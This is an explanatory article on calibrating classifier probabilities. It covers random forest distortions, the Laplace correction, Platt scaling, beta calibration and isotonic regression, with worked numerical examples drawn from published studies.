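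According to *Using Background Knowledge from Preceding Studies*, Malley and colleagues instead designed "probability forests" both to separate the classes well and to estimate probabilities consistently, meaning that the estimates approach the true values as the amount of data grows.

### Near 0 and 1, tree errors go only one way

Suppose a case certainly does not belong to class 1, but 8 of 100 trees mistakenly put it in a class 1 leaf. The forest averages the trees' predictions, which gives a probability of 0.08. No tree can predict less than 0 to offset the errors, so the forest predicts 0 only if every tree does. For a case that certainly belongs to class 1, the same error rate gives 0.92.

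In the middle of the scale, trees can err in both directions, so their errors largely cancel. If each tree's output of 0 or 1 flips with probability e, a forest that would have predicted t instead predicts t + e(1 − 2t) on average. With e = 0.08, a prediction of 0.1 becomes 0.164, 0.3 becomes 0.332, and 0.5 stays the same. Adding trees does not remove this error, because the average converges to the same shifted value.

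This explanation comes from *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (2005). Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared ten learning methods on eight two-class problems, training each model on 4,000 cases and fitting corrections on 1,000 others. They tried many settings for each method and drew a reliability diagram for the best-calibrated version on each problem.

| Problem | Class to detect | Share of cases | Forest's calibration |
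|---|---|---|---|
| LETTER.P2 | Letters A to M, against N to Z | 53% | Poor, clear S-shape |
| LETTER.P1 | The letter O, against the other letters | 3% | Off, clear S-shape |
| HS | One type of soybean field | 24% | Off, milder S-shape |
| COV_TYPE | The largest class, against the rest | 36% | Off, milder S-shape |
| MEDIS | Medical data | 11% | Off, milder S-shape |
| MG | Medical data | 17% | Good |
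| ADULT | Data from a public repository | 25% | Good |
| SLAC | Data from a particle accelerator | 50% | Good |

The S-shape on five of the eight problems indicates underconfidence. Two comparisons support the explanation. Bagged trees, which use bootstrap samples but choose among all the features at every split, were well calibrated on most of the problems. Random forests restrict each split to a few random features, which makes single trees more erratic and produces more strays. Calibration also differed between problems as expected. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana inferred from the neural networks' predictions that the letter and soybean problems have well-defined classes, so many true probabilities are near 0 or 1. The classes overlap heavily in the SLAC problem, and the forest was well calibrated there.

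Despite these distortions, forests, bagged trees and neural networks had the best log loss and squared error of the ten methods in the study before any correction. After correction, the best were boosted trees (trained in sequence, each one improving on those before it), forests and support vector machines, which look for the widest possible gap between two classes. A forest can have a noticeable calibration loss and still beat better-calibrated methods because it tells cases apart so well.

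The SPF dataset in Shaker and Hüllermeier's study, with 1,941 cases and 33 features, shows how far a forest's probabilities can be pulled toward the middle. A forest with default settings was right on 99.4% of cases, but its log loss was 0.104, so it typically gave the true class a probability of about 0.90. If it had assigned 99.4% to its predicted class every time, its log loss would have been 0.035. Tuning the settings, including the number of features tried at each split, produced a forest with no mistakes and a log loss of 0.00001. A likely reason for the difference is that a few features determine the class, and a default tree considers only 5 of the 33 at each split.

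### Averaging calibrated forecasts makes them underconfident

Averaging can cause underconfidence even if every tree is calibrated. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example with two forecasters, A and B, in which the four combinations of reports are equally common.

| Report of A | Report of B | How often the event happens | Average report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 50% | 0.50 |
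| 0.75 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 100% | 0.75 |

When A reports 0.25, the event happens 0% of the time in one row and 50% in the other, which averages 25%. The same check works for every report of A and B, so both are calibrated. But their average is not calibrated, because the event never happens when it is 0.25 and always happens when it is 0.75. Each forecaster has evidence that the other lacks, so when they agree, more confidence is justified than either has alone, but averaging their reports doesn't add any.

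The average is still a better forecast than either forecaster's alone, with an expected log loss of 0.490 instead of 0.562. Replacing the average's forecasts of 0.25 with 0 and 0.75 with 1 would lower its log loss to 0.347, so 0.144 of the 0.490 is calibration loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado found a similar pattern in simulated data, where two models that each used one of two features were nearly calibrated but their average was much less so.

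Statisticians who combine experts' forecasts have known of this problem for decades. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) cites Hora's 2004 proof that a weighted average of two different calibrated forecasts of a continuous quantity is never calibrated. For forecasts of events, it cites Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995) and Ranjan and Gneiting (2010). Ranjan and Gneiting also showed that passing the average through a curve can improve it. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, concludes that seeking out diverse forecasts usually helps when predicting a single number but can harm a probability forecast.

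We can calculate the direction and size of the effect by fitting a straight line to a plot of the outcomes, coded as 0 and 1, against a forecaster's reports. A calibrated forecaster has a slope of 1. A slope above 1 means that the event's frequency changes more than the reports do, which is underconfidence, and a slope below 1 means overconfidence. The slope equals the covariance of outcome and report divided by the variance of the report, so for a calibrated forecaster the two are equal.

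Now average several calibrated forecasters. The covariance of the outcome with the average report is the average of their covariances, and therefore the average of their variances. Let V be the variance of the average report, and let D be the forecasters' disagreement, the mean squared distance between their individual reports and the average report. Calibrated forecasters all have the same mean report, which is the event's overall frequency, so their variances average V + D. Dividing by V gives

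slope of the average = 1 + D/V

The slope exceeds 1 whenever the forecasters ever disagree, and it grows with their disagreement. In the example, V and D are both 0.031, so the slope is 2. If the forecasters all have the same slope b instead of 1, and the same mean report, the formula becomes

slope of the average = b × (1 + D/V)

The trees in a forest usually have calibration slopes well below 1, because a tree that reports only 0 or 1 is overconfident if it is ever wrong. The forest's slope is close to 1 only if averaging happens to cancel the trees' overconfidence.

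This also explains why calibrating the trees before averaging them can make the forest's calibration worse. Shaker and Hüllermeier cite two 2021 studies, by Wu and Gales and by Rahaman and Thiéry, which found that this generally happened with ensembles. Calibrating the trees raises b to 1, which removes the overconfidence that had offset the effect of averaging.

### Overlapping classes make the reports too extreme

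Suppose that class 1 has a true probability of 0.8 in some region, and that each tree copies the label of one training case there. With an unlimited supply of independent cases, 80% of the trees would predict class 1, and the forest's probability would be correct. But all the trees learn from the same training set. If only five training cases lie near the new case, and the trees are equally likely to copy each one, adding trees only brings the forest's probability closer to the share of class 1 among those five. The chance that all five belong to class 1 is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the forest then gives class 1 a probability of 1 instead of 0.8. With twenty nearby cases, the chance that all of them belong to class 1 falls to about 1%.

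The slope formula shows how the two distortions trade off. Each tree errs independently in the first row below, while in the other rows many trees copy labels from a few nearby training cases. The classes are equally common in every row.

| True probabilities | Trees | Slope of one tree | 1 + D/V | Slope of the forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Each wrong on 8% of cases | 0.84 | 1.42 | 1.19 (underconfident) |
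| 0.2 or 0.8 | Copy one of 20 nearby labels | 0.36 | 2.55 | 0.92 (slightly overconfident) |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | Copy one of 5 nearby labels | 0.36 | 2.05 | 0.74 (overconfident) |
| 0.5 for every case | Copy one of 5 nearby labels | 0 | 5 | 0 (reports vary, the frequency does not) |

Shaker and Hüllermeier tested the effect of overlap on artificial data. They drew 1,000 cases from two bell-shaped distributions, one for each class, and moved the distributions apart in 20 steps, from complete overlap to none. They repeated the experiment five times with 2, 5, 10 and 20 features. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could measure the squared distance between each reported probability and the true one, which captures calibration loss and grouping loss together. They compared a default forest of 100 trees, a forest of 500 trees and a tuned forest of 100 trees.

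When the classes overlapped heavily, especially with only two features, the default forest and the larger one both gave overly extreme probabilities. Adding trees did not help, which is consistent with the five-neighbour example, but tuning the forest or correcting its probabilities afterwards did. With complete overlap, the best tree has no splits and predicts the overall class frequencies. The problem shrank as the number of features grew, because the trees became more diverse, which raises D. Shaker and Hüllermeier consider heavy overlap rare in practice, although it occurs when predicting a disease from a few weak risk factors.

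#### Training data give the wrong picture

In *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) investigated an unexpected result from a study of ovarian tumours. Their random forests had an AUC-ROC close to 1 on the training patients, which normally indicates overfitting, yet did about as well as other methods on new patients. They concluded that forests learn "local probability peaks" around training cases, and that these peaks have little effect on how well the forest ranks new cases.

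Fully grown trees produce a near-perfect training score because each tree gives the cases it trained on a probability of 1 if they belong to class 1 and 0 if they belong to class 0. Each case is in the bootstrap samples of about 63.2% of the trees, so the forest's probability is at least about 0.632 for a training case of class 1 and at most about 0.368 for one of class 0. Unless two identical cases have different labels, a large forest therefore ranks its training data almost perfectly, even if the labels are random. A fair probability for a training case has to come from the 36.8% of trees whose bootstrap samples left it out.

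Barreñada and colleagues then simulated 48 kinds of dataset and calculated the calibration slope. Like the slope above, it indicates overconfidence when it is below 1, but it comes from a logistic curve fitted to the log-odds of the reported probabilities. The median slope on the training data was always above 1, which suggests underconfidence, because a training case with a reported probability of 0.7 almost always belongs to class 1. The training slopes were almost unrelated to the slopes on new data (rank correlation −0.11). A developer who relied on the training data might make a forest's probabilities more extreme when they were already too extreme.

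On new data, the slope was higher when the classes were easier to separate, the training set was larger or the minimum leaf size was larger. These results agree with the calculations above, because each probability is based on more labels when the leaves or the training set are larger, and easier separation raises the slope of each tree. Larger leaves also improved the ranking of new cases. Barreñada and colleagues therefore argue against the common advice to grow trees fully when estimating probabilities.

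### Exact zeros

A forest gives a class a probability of exactly 0 if no tree puts the case in a leaf containing training examples of that class. If the case does belong to that class, its log loss is infinite, or a large finite value if the software sets a lower limit on probabilities. If each of 100 independent trees had a 0.02 chance of supporting the true class, the chance that none would support it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. With 500 trees, it would be 0.004%. Real trees are not independent, however, and if no training case of that class lies nearby, even a million trees may give it no support.

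Zeros and distorted probabilities also matter when a program multiplies a forest's probabilities. Wadekar, Pimpalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving gravitational wave search sensitivity with TIER*, use classifiers, including a random forest, to judge whether a candidate signal is a real gravitational wave or detector noise. For each detector, they multiply the candidate's existing score by the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the signal is real. A probability of 0.99 multiplies the score by 99, while 0.92 multiplies it by only 11.5, so a small pull toward the middle can remove most of a strong candidate's advantage. A probability of 0 from one detector would reduce the candidate's score to 0. To reduce overfitting, Wadekar and colleagues limit the trees' depth and require a minimum number of cases for a split, which should also make zeros rarer.

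### Depth and leaf size

On a second artificial dataset, with two features and two overlapping classes, Shaker and Hüllermeier compared forests with maximum depths of 2, 4 and 8. The forest with a maximum depth of 4 came closest to the true probabilities. As with single trees, extra splits lower the grouping loss at first, but past a certain depth the calibration loss rises by more than the grouping loss falls. The best depth depends on the data.

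Tuning the forest can bring its probabilities closer to the true ones than correcting its output can. In another experiment, repeated 100 times, Shaker and Hüllermeier gave each class four clusters and fitted several correction methods on calibration sets of different sizes. Even with as many calibration cases as training cases, no corrected forest came as close to the true probabilities as the tuned forest did. This is likely because changing the depth can also lower the grouping loss, which no correction can do. Boström's sharpening formula, which has a single number to fit, needed the least calibration data.

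### More trees

On the same two-feature data, predicted probabilities scattered less around the true ones as the forest grew from 5 to 50 to 500 trees. Extra trees reduce random variation but cannot remove systematic bias in either direction. Shaker and Hüllermeier also compared three uncorrected forests on 30 real two-class datasets, with these average results:

| Forest | Accuracy | Brier score (one error counted) | Log loss | ECE |
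|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, 100 trees | 88.2% | 0.0856 | 0.340 | 0.081 |
| Default, 500 trees | 88.4% | 0.0848 | 0.303 | 0.081 |
| Tuned, 100 trees | 87.4% | 0.0881 | 0.302 | 0.077 |

Using five times as many trees lowered log loss by 11% but the Brier score by only 1%. This suggests that the main benefit was fewer zero probabilities for the true class, since removing them barely changes the Brier score. The clearest example is the datatrieve dataset, which has only 130 cases. Its log loss fell from 0.740 to 0.319, while its Brier score went from 0.0824 to 0.0820. At double precision, a prediction that gives the true class a probability of zero has a log loss of 36.0, and support from one tree in 500 reduces this to 6.2. Shaker and Hüllermeier tested each case five times, for a total of 650 predictions, so replacing about nine zeros in this way would explain the whole improvement in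 log loss.

The tuned forest's averages include one dataset of brain recordings on which tuning lowered accuracy from 93% to 72%, which suggests that the search for good settings went wrong there. Without that dataset, the tuned forest has the lowest average Brier score of the three (0.084, against 0.085 for 500 trees and 0.086 for the default) and the lowest average log loss (0.292, against 0.305 and 0.343).

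### The Laplace correction

The Laplace correction adds imaginary cases to each leaf, so no tree can output a probability of 0. In a two-class problem, a pure leaf of n cases gives its own class a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Many leaves in fully grown forests hold a single case, and each of these gives 2/3 instead of 1. If all the leaves were like this, the forest could never output a probability above 2/3 or below 1/3.

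Whether the correction helps therefore depends on which score is used. If all the trees agree on a case and every leaf involved holds one training case, the forest reports a probability of 1 without the correction and 2/3 with it. The correction raises the log loss of a correct prediction from 0 to 0.405 and lowers that of a wrong one from 36.0 to 1.10. Over such cases, it lowers the average log loss if more than 1.1% of the predictions are wrong. It lowers the average Brier score only if more than 16.7% are wrong, because the Brier score of a single wrong prediction is at most 1.

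Shaker and Hüllermeier ran the forests and correction methods with and without the Laplace correction on the 30 real datasets. The Laplace correction tended to worsen accuracy and the Brier score but improve log loss and ECE. Boström found in 2007 that it could harm accuracy, AUC-ROC and the Brier score. Accuracy can change because the correction gives larger leaves more influence. A one-case leaf of class A contributes 0.67 to that class, while an eight-case leaf of class B contributes 0.90 to class B. If zeros are the only concern, a developer can instead clip the forest's final average at a small floor, which leaves the other probabilities unchanged.

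## How does Platt scaling correct probabilities?

Platt scaling leaves the classifier unchanged, unlike tuning a forest's depth or applying the Laplace correction. It uses a separate calibration set to learn an S-shaped curve that turns each output into a new probability. Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, designed it for classifiers that do not report probabilities. A support vector machine computes a score f for each case, positive on one side of the boundary between two classes and negative on the other. A case with a score of 2 lies further from the boundary than one with a score of 1, but we cannot tell from the scores how much more likely it is to belong to class 1.

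Training the machine on log loss would give probabilities directly, but it would then have to store most of its training cases to make predictions, whereas a support vector machine usually stores only some of them. Platt found that a support vector machine with a curve fitted to its outputs afterwards gave probabilities about as good as those from direct training.

### The curve and how to fit it

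Platt's curve, called a sigmoid, has two adjustable numbers, A and B:

P(Y = 1 | f) = 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B))

Rewriting the formula in log-odds shows what it assumes:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = −Af − B

Platt scaling assumes that the log-odds of class 1 are a linear function of the score f, written as −(Af + B). If higher scores make class 1 more likely, A is negative, so the cases stay in the same order and AUC-ROC does not change. Accuracy can change because the cut-off moves from f = 0 to f = −B/A, where the probability is 0.5.

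To find A and B, a developer minimises the log loss on the calibration set:

−Σ [t ln p + (1 − t) ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the curve's probability for a case and t is the case's target. If the targets are the labels, 1 and 0, the fit is logistic regression with the score as its only feature. At the minimum, the differences t − p add up to zero, so the corrected probabilities have the same average as the targets. The fit therefore removes any overall tendency to report probabilities that are too high or too low, at least on the calibration set.

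#### Softened targets

Platt did not use 1 and 0 as targets. With N₊ cases of class 1 and N₋ cases of class 0 in the calibration set, the targets are

t = (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for class 1, and t = 1/(N₋ + 2) for class 0

With 10 cases of class 1 and 90 of class 0, the target labels are 11/12 = 0.917 and 1/92 = 0.011. This is the Laplace correction again, applied to labels instead of tree leaves. Someone who initially treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then sees ten successes in ten trials, should estimate the probability of success as 11/12, not 1.

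The softened targets matter most when the scores separate the classes perfectly. Suppose all 10 cases of class 1 have a score of 1 and all 90 cases of class 0 have a score of −1. With targets of 1 and 0, a steeper curve always has a lower log loss, so the fit never converges and the probabilities approach 0 and 1. With the softened targets, the best curve has A = −3.45 and B = 1.06. It gives probabilities of 0.917 at a score of 1, 0.011 at −1 and 0.26 at 0.

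Adjusting the labels introduces a slight bias. In this example, the corrected probabilities average 10.1%, although class 1 makes up 10% of the cases. The bias vanishes as the calibration set grows, and many later users of the method leave the labels at 0 and 1.

#### A numerical repair

The fitting problem has no false minima, and it has a single solution unless every case has the same score. Platt's published program could still go wrong. In 2007, Lin, Lin and Weng pointed out in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* that it used the last case's target for every case when it calculated the loss. It also computed 1 − p by subtraction, which fails when p is close to 1. With f = 1, A = −64 and B = 0, the true value of 1 − p is about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸, but subtraction in double precision gives 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Platt's program replaced that logarithm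 with −200.

Lin and colleagues rearranged the formula so that the subtraction disappears:

loss of one case = t(Af + B) + ln(1 + exp(−Af − B))

They also replaced the search procedure with Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss to choose each step, and shortened any step that did not lower the loss enough. After correcting the error in the targets, they compared the two programs on 110 fitting problems from each of two datasets. On one dataset the results were the same. On the other, Platt's program averaged 589 overflow errors per problem and ended with a slightly higher loss, 158.62 against 157.83. Their version had no overflow errors. The widely used package LIBSVM has included it since version 2.6.

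### Why a sigmoid?

Suppose that the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, with mean μ₁ in class 1, mean μ₀ in class 0 and the same variance σ² in both. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, show that the sigmoid is then exactly right. The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities at a score s is

[(s − μ₀)² − (s − μ₁)²] / 2σ² = γ(s − m), with γ = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ² and m = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2

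The s² terms cancel because the variances are equal, which leaves a straight line with slope γ. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of class 1 are this line plus ln(π/(1 − π)), where π is the overall frequency of class 1. The result is Platt's formula with A = −γ, and π affects only B. If the means are 1 and −1 and the variance is 1, a score of 1 gives a probability of 0.88 when the classes are equally common. When class 1 makes up 10% of the cases, the same score gives 0.45.

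The argument fails when the variances are unequal. If the standard deviation is 0.5 in class 1 and 1 in class 0, with the means unchanged and the classes equally common, the probability of class 1 is 0.94 at a score of 1 but 0.008 at a score of 4. Far from both means, class 0 is more likely because its distribution is wider. Platt objected to an earlier method that fitted a separate variance to each class, because its probability curve could fall as the score rose.

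Platt did not assume normal scores either, and the score densities he plotted looked roughly exponential. The logarithm of the ratio of two exponential densities is also linear in the score, so they lead to the same sigmoid. The method needs only this linear relationship, whatever the shape of each distribution.

### Which distortions the curve can undo

The sigmoid suits a classifier whose predicted probabilities cluster near the middle, because it is steep at the centre and flat at the ends, so it lowers a prediction of 0.3 and raises one of 0.7. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found the matching S-shape in the reliability diagrams of support vector machines and, on seven of their eight problems, boosted trees. It was more marked in these models than in random forests. Platt scaling largely removed it from the boosted trees and greatly lowered their log loss.

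Naive Bayes, a classifier that multiplies the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent, has the opposite fault. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beyond sigmoids*, a longer version of their paper, illustrate it with one calibrated feature that the data contain k times. If the feature alone justifies a probability x, naive Bayes reports

s = xᵏ / (xᵏ + (1 − x)ᵏ)

which multiplies the log-odds by k. With three copies, a true 0.6 becomes 0.77 and a true 0.9 becomes 0.999. The curve that undoes this is an inverted S, flat in the middle and steep at both ends, and no choice of A and B gives the sigmoid that shape. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that Platt scaling still improved naive Bayes somewhat, but they judged the sigmoid the wrong curve for it.

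Platt scaling can also make probabilities worse. Kull and colleagues show that it increased both log loss and the Brier score for naive Bayes on a dataset of vowel sounds and for AdaBoost, a boosting method, on satellite images.

Kull and colleagues say AdaBoost tends to give reports near 0 and 1, which seems to contradict Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's earlier finding that boosted trees gave reports near the middle. The results may differ because boosting produces a weighted vote, which programs can convert into a probability in different ways. A reliability diagram of the actual reports is therefore a better guide to the right correction than the name of the classifier.

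### Why the input scale matters

Platt scaling passes a linear function of the classifier's score through a sigmoid. It was designed for support vector machines, whose scores can be any real number. Many people now apply the same formula to probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. No choice of parameters leaves every probability unchanged, so the formula distorts a classifier that was already calibrated.

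For a calibrated classifier whose reports are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the sigmoid with the lowest expected log loss has A = −5.2 and B = 2.6. It changes the reports as follows.

| Calibrated report | After Platt scaling on the raw probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.069 |
| 0.01 | 0.073 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 |
| 0.3 | 0.261 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |

The expected log loss rises only from 0.500 to 0.505, but no reported probability can now fall below 6.9%. A doctor who followed the 3% rule for suspected cancer would therefore send every patient for tests. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana saw a milder version of this in neural networks, which were well calibrated on nearly all the problems they studied. Platt scaling fitted the ends of the scale badly and pushed the networks' predictions away from 0 and 1.

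The remedy is to convert each reported probability s to log-odds before fitting the line:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a × ln(s / (1 − s)) + c

With a = 1 and c = 0, the reported probability stays the same. Values of a above 1 correct underconfidence, and values below 1 correct overconfidence. Setting a to 1/3 repairs the naive Bayes example with three copies of a feature exactly, so the method's failure on inverted S-shapes applies only to raw probabilities. If c is fixed at 0, the formula becomes the two-class form of temperature scaling. Published results for "Platt scaling" may come from applying it to either raw probabilities or log-odds. *Probability Calibration Trees* (Leathart, Frank and colleagues, 2017), for example, converts probabilities to log-odds first.

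Log-odds have a drawback for forests, because a forest can report exactly 0, which has log-odds of minus infinity. The developer first has to raise such reports to a small positive floor, and the choice of floor affects the fit. A floor of 10⁻¹⁵ has log-odds of −34.5, compared with −4.6 for a report of 0.01, so one case with a report of 0 that belongs to class 1 could flatten the whole fitted line. Leathart and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Rüping, which found that outliers strongly affect Platt scaling. A floor close to the smallest non-zero report the forest can give would limit this effect.

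### Correcting an underconfident forest

Suppose a forest gives only four different probabilities on a calibration set of 1,000 cases. The third column of the table lists how often class 1 actually occurred, which shows the S-shaped distortion. The last two columns show the results of fitting each version of the method with labels of 0 and 1 as targets.

| Forest's report | Cases | Share in class 1 | Corrected on log-odds | Corrected on the raw probability |
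|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 300 | 1% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| 0.3 | 200 | 16% | 15.3% | 12.7% |
| 0.7 | 200 | 84% | 84.7% | 87.3% |
| 0.9 | 300 | 99% | 98.8% | 97.9% |

On the log-odds scale, the best fit is a = 2.02 and c = 0. The correction of a report of 0.1 takes three steps:

1. Convert the report to log-odds: ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.197.
2. Multiply by a and add c: −2.197 × 2.02 + 0 = −4.438.
3. Convert back to a probability: 1/(1 + e^4.438) = 0.012.

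Platt scaling lowers the forest's log loss on these cases from 0.273 to 0.210, and the raw version lowers it to 0.213. Replacing each report with the observed share would give 0.209, so both versions remove nearly all of the calibration loss when the distortion is S-shaped. Accuracy remains 93% because every report stays on the same side of 0.5.

The two versions differ more outside the range of the data. For a new case with a report of 0.02, the log-odds version gives 0.04% and the raw version gives 1.0%. The calibration set contains no reports that low, so it cannot be used to tell which estimate is closer to the true probability.

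### The undersampling study

Undersampling makes the choice of scale especially important. When an event is rare, such as a fraudulent payment, developers often train on all the cases where it happened and only a random fraction of the others. The classifier then reports probabilities that are much too high for real cases. If a fraction w of the other cases remains, and g is the true probability in the reduced data, Bayes' rule gives the probability in the full data as

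p = gw / (1 − g + gw), or ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(g / (1 − g)) + ln w

With w = 0.1, a report of 0.5 should become 0.09 and a report of 0.9 should become 0.47. On the log-odds scale, every report shifts by ln 0.1 = −2.30. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) use this formula in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* to prove that Platt scaling on raw probabilities cannot correct a classifier that learned the reduced data perfectly. Platt scaling on log-odds can correct it, with a = 1 and c = ln w. They also prove that the raw version works if a sigmoid relates the classifier's reports to the true probabilities in the reduced data.

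The table shows each method's typical error (root mean squared error), in percentage points, on simulated data with known true probabilities. The event has an average probability of 2.1%, and the calibration set has one million cases. The "flexible curve" replaces the straight line in the log-odds with a smooth curve fitted to the data.

| Classifier trained on reduced data | Raw probability | Log-odds | Log-odds, flexible curve | Bayes formula alone |
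|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Reports pushed towards 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 1.30 |
| Reports pushed towards 0 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 5.69 |
| Nearly right on average, with random errors | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The raw version was best only for the classifier that pushed its reported probabilities towards 0.5. That result favours the raw version more than real data would, because Phelps and colleagues created the distortion with the same kind of curve that the raw version fits. They expect real classifiers to deviate from a perfect sigmoid.

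Some of these errors barely affect log loss. For the perfect classifier, the raw version had nine times the typical error of the log-odds version, but its average log loss was 0.09573, compared with 0.09568. The raw version made its largest errors on the few cases where the event was most likely, severely underestimating those probabilities. Phelps and colleagues point out that these are usually the cases people care about most. They also warn that raw Platt scaling can mislead a developer choosing between classifiers. After this correction, the classifier that had pushed its reports towards 0.5 scored better than the perfect one.

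In their real example, the task is to predict a type of tree cover from ten features of the land, and 7.1% of the 38,500 cases are of that type. They trained a small neural network on half of the data, keeping only about a tenth of the cases not of that type. They used a sixth of the data to fit the corrections and another sixth to test them.

| Correction | Total log loss on the test cases | Average per case | Brier score (one error counted) |
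|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, raw probability | 523 | 0.082 | 0.0245 |
| Bayes formula alone | 500 | 0.078 | 0.0228 |
| Platt scaling, log-odds | 493 | 0.077 | 0.0227 |

Phelps and colleagues report the totals, and dividing them by about 6,417 test cases gives the averages. Converting the input to log-odds lowered the log loss by 6%. The flexible curve gave no further improvement, with a total log loss of 493. These results come from one network on one split of one dataset, so the narrow gap between the last two rows could easily be chance, but the raw version's poor result agrees with the proof. They advise using the raw version after undersampling only if it would have suited the classifier without undersampling, and otherwise fitting a flexible curve to the log-odds. In the simulations, that curve needed more data than the straight line when the event was very rare.

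### Beta calibration

A straight line in the log-odds treats both ends of the scale alike. If a classifier's low reports are underconfident and its high reports are overconfident, a single value of a cannot correct both. Beta calibration, which Kull and colleagues introduced, uses separate numbers for the two ends:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a ln s − b ln(1 − s) + c

Near 0, ln s changes quickly and ln(1 − s) hardly changes, so a controls the low reports. The reverse is true near 1, so b controls the high ones. For example, with a = 2, b = 0.5 and c = 1.04, a report of 0.1 becomes 0.03, 0.5 stays the same and 0.9 becomes 0.88. Setting a = b gives Platt scaling on the log-odds, and a = b = 1 with c = 0 leaves the reports unchanged.

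The name comes from the beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. Kull and colleagues repeated the derivation of the sigmoid with beta distributions in place of normal ones, since a probability cannot follow a normal distribution, which extends to infinity in both directions. If the reports have density proportional to s^(α₁−1)(1 − s)^(β₁−1) in class 1 and s^(α₀−1)(1 − s)^(β₀−1) in class 0, the ratio of the densities is proportional to

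s^(α₁−α₀) / (1 − s)^(β₀−β₁)

The logarithm of the ratio gives the formula above, with a = α₁ − α₀ and b = β₀ − β₁. As with the sigmoid, only the ratio has to take this form, not the two distributions.

Beta calibration is as easy to fit as Platt scaling, since any logistic regression program can do it with two features, ln s and −ln(1 − s). The fit could in principle give a negative a or b, which would make the corrected probability fall as the reported one rises over part of the scale. Kull and colleagues never saw this in their experiments, but they suggest dropping the feature concerned and refitting if it happens. On the satellite images, where Platt scaling had made AdaBoost's probabilities worse, beta calibration fitted an inverted S-shaped curve and improved them. On the vowel data, where naive Bayes was already quite well calibrated, it learned a curve that left the probabilities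 almost unchanged.

Kull and colleagues also used this last property to build a statistical test of calibration. They fit the beta curve and measure its distance from the line that leaves reports unchanged. If the distance is larger than chance would produce for a calibrated classifier, they conclude that the classifier is miscalibrated.

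## How does isotonic regression correct probabilities?

Platt scaling and beta calibration each assume that the right correction follows a curve of a particular shape. Isotonic regression assumes only that a case with a higher score is at least as likely to belong to class 1. Sort the n calibration cases by score, and let y_1 to y_n be their labels, 0 or 1. The method chooses the corrected probabilities r_1 to r_n that minimise

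Σ (y_i − r_i)², subject to r_1 ≤ r_2 ≤ … ≤ r_n

Isotonic regression would fit the labels best by copying them, but the fitted probability must never decrease as the score rises. When a positive case is followed by a negative case with a higher score, the two must therefore share a value.

The scores affect the fit only through their order, so probabilities and log-odds give the same corrected values on the calibration set. The choice of input scale therefore hardly matters here, though it matters a lot for Platt scaling. Forest probabilities of exactly 0 don't need to be raised to a small positive value before the fit.

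In *An Empirical Distribution Function for Sampling with Incomplete Information* (1955), Ayer, Brunk and colleagues published the algorithm that solves this problem. One of their examples was bio-assay, which estimates how the chance of a biological response rises with the dose. The method reached classifiers much later. In *Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers* (2001), Zadrozny and Elkan recommended histogram binning for naive Bayes, and smoothing with a new kind of pruning for decision trees. They proposed isotonic regression in *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates* (2002). It resembles binning, except that the labels determine where the bins begin and end. In *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023), Berta, Bach and Jordan note that fixed bins work badly when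 most scores fall in a small part of the scale.

### Pooling adjacent violators, step by step

Suppose eight calibration cases, sorted by score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm starts by putting each case in its own group, with the case's label as the group's value. Whenever a group's value is higher than the next group's, the algorithm merges the two and sets the new group's value to the average label of its cases.

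1. Case 3 has a value of 1 and case 4 has 0, so they merge and both get 1/2.
2. Case 6 has a value of 1 and case 7 has 0, so they also merge and get 1/2.
3. Case 5 has a value of 1, which is now higher than the 1/2 after it. Cases 5, 6 and 7 merge, and their labels 1, 1 and 0 average 2/3.
4. No value is higher than the next, so the algorithm stops.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
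| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After step 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After step 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| After step 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The order of the merges doesn't matter, because the problem has only one solution. Ayer and colleagues also gave a formula for it. For each case i at or before case t, the formula finds the lowest average label among the stretches that start at i and end at t or later. The value for case t is the highest of these minimums. For case 5, the lowest average among the stretches that start at case 5 is 2/3 (cases 5 to 7). Every earlier start has a lower minimum, so the value is 2/3.

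Isotonic regression groups cases with the same score and averages their labels. The forest in the Platt scaling example gave only four different scores, and the share of class 1 never fell as the score rose. Isotonic regression therefore returns those shares unchanged, which gives the lowest log loss that any remapping of the scores can achieve on those cases.

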